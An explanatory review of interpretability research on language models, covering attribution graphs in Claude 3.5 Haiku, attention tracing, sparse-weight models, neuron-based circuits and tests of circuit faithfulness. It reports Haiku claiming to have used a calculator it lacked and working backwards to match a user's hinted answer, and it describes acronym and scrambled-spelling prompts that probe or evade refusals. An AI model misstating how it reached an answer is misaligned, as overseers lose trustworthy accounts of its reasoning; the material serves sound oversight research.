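Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it might first identify the state and then the state's capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports both routes in the graph. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The other route was a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

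To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features in the original model to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something other than a capital.

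Lindsey and colleagues also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and collected the features for California. When they inserted these features into the model's run on the original prompt and suppressed the ones for Texas, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, since general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. The effects on other features are weaker evidence because the intervention itself guarantees some of them, so the researchers gave most weight to changes in the model's output.

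### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible rhymes active in Haiku before it began a line of verse, although a model that writes one token at a time could in principle choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break between the two.

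When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the line, by promoting features for comparisons such as "like a". The researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

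The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words. When the model does plan, the cause of a word may lie many tokens before it, so a graph of the last step alone could miss how the model chose it.

### Sums and written reasoning

For 36 + 59, Haiku works along two paths at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other works out the last digit, using features that act like entries in an addition table, including one for numbers that end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same logic,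 so the account gets the structure right but doesn't predict every answer.

When asked how it had reached 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer exchange contained the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to produce explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process.

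This matters for people who rely on a chain of thought to learn why a model acted. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples:

- On a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working out the root of 64, as its written reasoning indicated.
- On one that involved the cosine of 23423, which the model can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, although the method might have missed one.
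- On the same cosine problem with a hint that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards. Its next step was to multiply by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8.

Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the hint, the written reasoning in the cosine problem always arrived at the answer the user suggested, while in the square-root problem the model always reached the correct one. Varying the hint needs no access to the model's internals, but the researchers had used the graph to identify the hint as the thing to change. The graph did not show why the model used the hint. The researchers had also chosen these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, so the examples are weak evidence of how easily an investigator without such a guess would spot the problem.

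### A late refusal

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a decision to refuse. They gave Haiku four words whose initials spell "bomb" and asked it to put the initials together and explain how to make what they spelled. It wrote the word, began to comply, and refused only in its second sentence.

The graph for the first word showed each letter adding to the output separately. No feature for the whole word's meaning was involved, so nothing could trigger a refusal until the model had written the word. It was harder to explain why the model still didn't refuse at that point, because graphs include only active features and the refusal features were mostly inactive. The researchers compared the prompt with a direct request and hypothesized that the model had not connected the word "bomb" with the request to make one. Activating a "make a bomb" feature on that word, at ten times the strength it reached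 later in the answer, could make the model refuse immediately.

The start of a new sentence also seemed to matter. Switching off "new sentence" features while holding attention patterns fixed made the model refuse without first writing "However". When the researchers let the attention patterns change, the same intervention made the model keep complying. A graph that holds attention fixed therefore leaves out the key mechanism for this decision.

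### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One reason for the failures is that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular words. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that information about "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out why the model attended to that word, which is the key to how an induction head works. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph connects the letter B to the answer "B" without showing how the model selected that option.

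Error terms can also hide the computation, because they have no inputs in the graph and so can't be traced further back. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, disguising the request with scrambled capitals and spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. The transcoder was presumably trained on little text like it. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because a person trying to get around a model's safeguards is likely to write unusual prompts.

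A graph also covers only one prompt. Generalising from it is difficult, partly because a single concept may be split among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Some of the transcoder's connections are the same for every prompt, but these can be strong even between features that are never active together. For small sums, the researchers removed much of this interference by looking only at features active on addition problems, but elsewhere they found the general connections hard to understand.

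As a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rankings from these two measures had a correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the corrected stand-in and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

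Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a graph may reveal a safety problem, but that finding none is only slight evidence that a model is safe, since the method could easily have missed one.

### Where attention goes, and why

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added part of what was missing. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score it gives an earlier token is

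score = x_q · W · x_k,

where x_q is the residual stream at the position the head is working on, x_k is the stream at the earlier token, and W is a matrix of learned weights. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus terms for biases and errors. Researchers can list the pairs that contribute most.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from the score calculation in a set of important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

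On a question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads attended to the option where a "correct answer" feature was active. The researchers could change the model's choice by suppressing this feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. Error terms hid how the model determined that 1945 was correct, so the researchers could explain only how it selected the option, much as in Chinchilla.

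In another case, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads responded when the object and the colour fitted together, others when they clashed, and changing the inputs to these heads turned a "Yes" into a "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but it did not seem to do so.

Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer to establish which head carried each connection, but influences through the MLP layers were then no longer linear and might be more specific to the prompt. The attention scores also don't fully explain the attention weights, because the weight on one token depends on the scores of the others, so a low score elsewhere can matter as much as a high one.

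It is also unclear how widely the "correct answer" mechanism applies. The forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* tested Llama 3 models with the options placed before the question, so the models couldn't mark an option as correct while processing it. The author acknowledges testing only this family of models and looking only at the heads with the largest direct effects, which could miss a "correct answer" circuit that works indirectly.

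### Wrong answers under signs of harmful intent

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used these methods on a small decision with some relevance to safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of the researchers' two-option questions correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

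They considered three explanations. If the statement had changed which option the model represented as true, the "correct answer" feature should have become more active on the wrong option, but in 93% of cases it remained more active on the right one. If a later part of the model had reversed a correct choice, the heads that select answers should still have attended to the right option, but often they did not. The remaining explanation was that the statement interfered with the heads themselves.

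The interference came from a feature the researchers called "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, it combined with features for harmful phrases to lower the attention score. In one of these heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features.

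Suppressing this feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only where some middle-layer heads compute what to attend to had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. On the other side of the mechanism, suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore accuracy, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm may be represented by several features across many layers, and error terms also interacted with the refusal feature.

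With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that deliberately chose the wrong answer every time would score close to zero. The score fits the researchers' finding that the two options received similar attention, with the wrong one often slightly ahead. They didn't establish how the behaviour arose. The base model, which hadn't yet been trained to be an assistant, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statements. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

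### Open tools and longer outputs

Outside researchers can now make their own graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library and a website for viewing the graphs, with examples from Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, which have roughly two billion and one billion weights. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) described the library, which also lets users modify features and see how the output changes.

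Training the transcoders still takes a lot of computing power and storage. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in *CLT-Forge*. Training took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and the activations it needed filled about 4 terabytes even after compression. Their graphs still held attention fixed.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes a different approach to attention, training GPT-2 further so that it attends to fewer tokens. In ten graphs, 90% of the attention effects then came from 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than in the original model. The altered model is easier to explain, but the results do not explain how the original model works.

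Other work tries to reduce the manual labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically, and *ADAG* (2026) groups the parts of a graph and describes each group in words. ADAG uses the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. This may lose less than one would expect, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are essentially neurons.

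Each graph explains one token, so longer outputs require more graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. It then looks for where the text doesn't match the internal computation. An agent's trajectory adds tool results and many more model calls, and a complete explanation would have to connect the graphs across all of them.

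In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitoring models' activations and investigating why they misbehave. The team shifted partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less reasoning to read and check.

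## Simpler circuits through sparse training and through neurons

Transcoders only approximate the MLP layers they replace, so attribution graphs need error terms. Two recent lines of work avoid this approximation. Researchers at OpenAI trained new models with so few connections that their circuits are small. Researchers at the lab Transluce and the startup Goodfire used ordinary models and returned to analyzing single neurons, an approach much of the field had abandoned because of superposition.

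### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, model nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections from small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping a smaller share as training went on. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

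To isolate circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. Their nodes were much finer than whole attention heads. A node was one neuron, or one coordinate of what a head or layer reads or writes, and an edge was one nonzero weight. They gave each node a number τ that switches it on or off:

x̃ = H(τ) · x + (1 − H(τ)) · x̄.

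Here x is the node's activation, x̄ is its average over the training text, and H is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise. They then adjusted all the τ values to minimize both the task error and the size of the circuit, with a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

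The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single quote. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. There, that signal determines which closing quote is selected.

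A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. For example, a flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2. A threshold between these values works until the nested list grows to 40 tokens and its average drops to 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists with a single bracket, and the full, unpruned model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction of a new failure is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the circuit's small size.

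The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that the researchers hoped to understand them without knowing the task in advance. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They hope to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look for the same patterns in larger models.

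They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quote signal and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

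### Follow-up work on sparse models

In the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program reproduced the smaller circuits and found that pruning could produce misleading ones. One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason to expect one in the full model.

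Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. Many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have used a different method. The post attributes the failures to the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. Gao and colleagues set ablated nodes to their average values, but the post's experiments set them to zero, which may have made the circuits less faithful.

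Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without first choosing a task. They disabled one weight at a time, found the text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short program stating when the weight matters. The program passed if restoring the weight only where the program applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. On fresh text, about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, as did about 10% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in the stories model's dense counterpart. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that holds up.

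*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses larger models, with about 416 million weights each. Depending on the model, between 0% and 90% of the weights are held at zero. The models predict tactics, which are commands that advance a proof, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Some learned through reinforcement learning, which is closer than code prediction to how developers train agents. But even in the sparsest model, about one weight in ten is nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

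### What a gated neuron computes

If sparse models can't match the best dense ones, the alternative is to find better units inside the dense ones. Many current models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vectors g and u are learned weights. The neuron then adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero, so the first reading works as a gate. For example, readings of 3 and −2 give an activation of about −5.7, but changing the first reading to −3 gives only about 0.3.

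A negative activation adds the opposite of w, so one neuron can have two different functions, one for each sign. Goodfire's researchers describe these two "poles" separately.

### Transluce's neuron descriptions and circuits

In 2024, Transluce researchers described the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in ordinary language. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron. A second model predicted the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the researchers kept the description that gave the most accurate predictions.

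Transluce's later paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argues that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the output of a whole MLP layer, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits built from the neurons' separate activations were about 100 times smaller. Estimating each neuron's effect more accurately closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce almost perfectly how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

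The Transluce researchers also repeated Anthropic's test on the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they used the descriptions to select 23 of these by hand. The 23 fell into the same kinds of groups that Anthropic had found using transcoders on a different model, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other state capitals, but changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch most answers from the capital to the state.

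These circuits need no transcoder and have no error terms, but the method still holds attention weights fixed, so, like Anthropic's original graphs, it can't explain how those weights are computed. According to the paper, a reasonably complete circuit also contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A commenter on the forum post about sparse circuits suspected that ablations might be misleading in recent neuron work too, but had not checked. The risk is probably smaller here, since Transluce ranked neurons by their estimated effects rather than searching directly for a set that gave the right answers.

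### Goodfire's case for neurons

Goodfire researchers made a broader claim in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model he had helped to study, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

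When Cammarata retrained the model with more modern architectural features, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things, although superposition predicts that they would.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are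 included.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks, or experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' effect comes from extreme activations, roughly the highest 3% and the lowest 3% of all those they produce. The 2.9% rise is an average over text, though, so it could still hide serious damage on a few important tokens.

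Tigges and colleagues separated a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output in each context, then grouping similar subcircuits into "modes". Passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in each. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some have several unrelated roles. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

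The researchers then used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways:

| Test of the description | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will be active in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulate its activations, token by token, where they are strong | Recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron | The most damage that a simulation could have repaired |
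| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in the corpus | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The first comparison is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Telling apart two passages on the same subject would be harder. The simulation is a stronger test because the predicted activations have to work in place of the neuron's real ones inside the model, but it covers only strong activations.

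### Support and criticism

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor*. If most neurons do have short, accurate descriptions, reverse-engineering a whole model looks more feasible than it did when researchers had to train a dictionary for each model first. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

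Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, which Transluce's description of the neuron doesn't mention. But this neuron alone is little help in telling whether a model is representing passwords or scripture.

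Other researchers were sceptical. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University, who had commented on a draft of Transluce's circuit paper, called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Hilton's figure contradicts Cammarata's 90% less than it seems to, because a person could have a good description of what each neuron does without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce a complicated decision.

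In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model, and measured 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so explaining a single token in the largest model would mean accounting for far more neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the results hold for their unpublished architectures, but expects some of the work to transfer.

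Neurons may be useful for oversight even without a full account of how they combine. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

None of these studies traces an agent's choice of action through a circuit. The work on Lean models comes closest, because a tactic is a step towards a goal. But predicting one tactic is a much smaller problem than explaining a choice that depends on a long history of tool results.

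## Tests of whether circuit explanations are true

Pruning can find a tidy circuit even for a nonsense task, so a circuit that scores well may still describe the full model incorrectly. Researchers have looked for stricter criteria and tested their methods on networks whose workings they already know.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for indirect object identification by completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness. Call the full model's parts M and the circuit's parts C. If F(X) is the average score when researchers ablate everything outside the set X, the criteria are:

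- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: for every set K of parts in the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: for every part v in the circuit, there is a set K of other circuit parts such that F(C without K) clearly differs from F(C without K and v).

Suppose a model has three heads. Its score is 4 if head A or head B is working and 0 if neither is, and head D does nothing. A circuit containing only A scores 4, so it is perfectly faithful. But without A, the circuit scores 0 while the full model still scores 4, because B is still working. The circuit is incomplete, and anyone relying on it would wrongly expect disabling A to stop the behaviour.

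Adding B makes the circuit complete. Adding D as well would break minimality, because removing D never changes the score. The definition of minimality lets researchers remove other parts first because removing A from a circuit of A and B changes the score only after B is removed.

Without some limit on size, the full model would count as its own best explanation, since it is always faithful and complete. Completeness is harder to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets K, so researchers can test only some of them and may miss the ones that fail.

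### How the score depends on the test

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

A circuit's score depends partly on what replaces the outputs of the heads outside it. Suppose one of these heads outputs 5 on every prompt, plus or minus 1 depending on the names. Replacing the output with its average removes only the part that varies. Replacing it with zero also removes the 5, which other parts of the model may depend on. The same circuit might keep 3.6 of the full model's logit difference of 4.0 (90%) with averages, but only 2.4 (60%) with zeros.

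The order of the arithmetic matters too, as two invented prompts show:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 3.25 | 2.75 | 137.5% |

Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2.75 / 3.25, or about 85%. Averaging the two shares instead gives 137.5%. A prompt on which the full model scores the two answers almost equally can produce a very large share, because the divisor is close to zero.

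Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the indirect-object circuit, using the ratio of averages. When Miller and colleagues averaged the shares instead, the score was substantially higher. It also rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, with a median well over 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described the circuit in terms of connections. The score fell when Miller and colleagues ablated with activations from other prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position.

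The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. One of Conmy and colleagues' tiny test transformers came from Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. At each position, this transformer outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input of the same length. Setting its activation to zero removes that information, but replacing it with the activation from another input of the same length changes nothing, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation.

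Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, so ACDC appeared to fail when it used activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues left such connections out of the true circuits, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered them perfectly. Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation helps define the task. In the indirect-object task, a circuit found by ablating with zeros has to include what makes the model output a name at all, while one found by ablating with averages only has to include what determines which name it outputs.

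### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria pick out a unique explanation even when the researcher fixes the test. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to list every circuit in it.

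Researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "on", and AND if only activations above 0.75 do.

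Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be computed by many equivalent algorithms, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They chose two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold each one's intermediate values. To test a match, they copied an intermediate value from a run on one input into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This test is stricter than comparing outputs because it intervenes on the network's internal states, but it still didn't settle which algorithm the network used.

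As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so networks with less spare capacity may have fewer explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can list every valid explanation for a language model, so it is unknown how far the result carries over.

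Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to finding more than one explanation for the same network. Several explanations can be good enough if they are only meant to help people predict or control the network. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Researchers who want a unique explanation could instead require it to account for all of the network's states and justify anything they leave out. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

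Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They point out that biologists describe mechanisms at several levels without treating any level as the only correct one. This resolves only part of the difficulty, because Méloux and colleagues held the aim and the level of detail fixed and still found competing accounts that assigned different steps to the same network. That network computed XOR, which has only four input combinations, so the accounts never disagree about the output. In a language model, two accounts that fit every tested prompt could lead to different predictions about a new prompt.

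### Different circuits, perhaps the same mechanism

Two circuits can also contain different connections and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights continue a repeated sequence. They ran ACDC on inputs made of rare tokens, common tokens and tokens of intermediate frequency, three times for each frequency level, and obtained 75 circuits.

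The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but this does not necessarily mean that the models had a separate mechanism for each, because the connections found with only one kind of token also helped with the others. Except in the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests found separate mechanisms in them. Repeated runs on the same kind of token also gave different circuits, so the researchers recommend keeping only the connections that most runs select.

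Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found less reassuring variation in circuit explanations. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would submit the same description. He studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of how many important parts it had and where they were.

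The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement (41%) located the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28%) in late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider file such a claim only if at least 80% of defensible settings lead to it. When he left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits.

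Mahale argues that his circuits were not interchangeable, because they agreed little more than chance would predict on which prompts they got right. But the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so some of that disagreement may come from guessing. Part of the apparent conflict between his results and those of Makou and colleagues arises because he changed the method, while they changed the inputs and kept the method fixed. In both studies, a single run of a circuit-finding algorithm did not reliably show which parts of the model matter.

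### Models with known circuits

Researchers can check a circuit explanation against a known answer if they plant the circuit in the model themselves. Tracr does this by compiling programs into transformers, but the resulting weights are unnatural. InterpBench instead trains small transformers to carry out the steps of Tracr programs in assigned parts of the model, with a penalty if other parts contribute. These transformers look more like ordinary trained models but still have known circuits.

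The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines a planted circuit with tests on real models, which range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. For each task, the benchmark fixes the prompt pairs researchers use for patching.

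Instead of judging one circuit, MIB judges a method by the circuits it finds at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that match the model, including its weaknesses. If faithfulness were 1.3 at every size, CPR would be 1.3, which looks excellent, and CMD would be 0.3, which counts as an error. Minimality enters through the curve, since a good method reaches high faithfulness at small sizes. But circuits with more than half of the connections make up half of the range, so the scores reveal less about circuits small enough for a person to read.

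Attribution patching with integrated gradients, the method of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, did best on average. On the indirect-object task, its circuits had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 in the four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder science questions in Llama, the CMD was 0.22. The score for the planted circuit was how often a method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. Attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.71, and the best variant scored 0.81. A method can therefore find very faithful circuits in ordinary models and still make many mistakes when the correct circuit is known.

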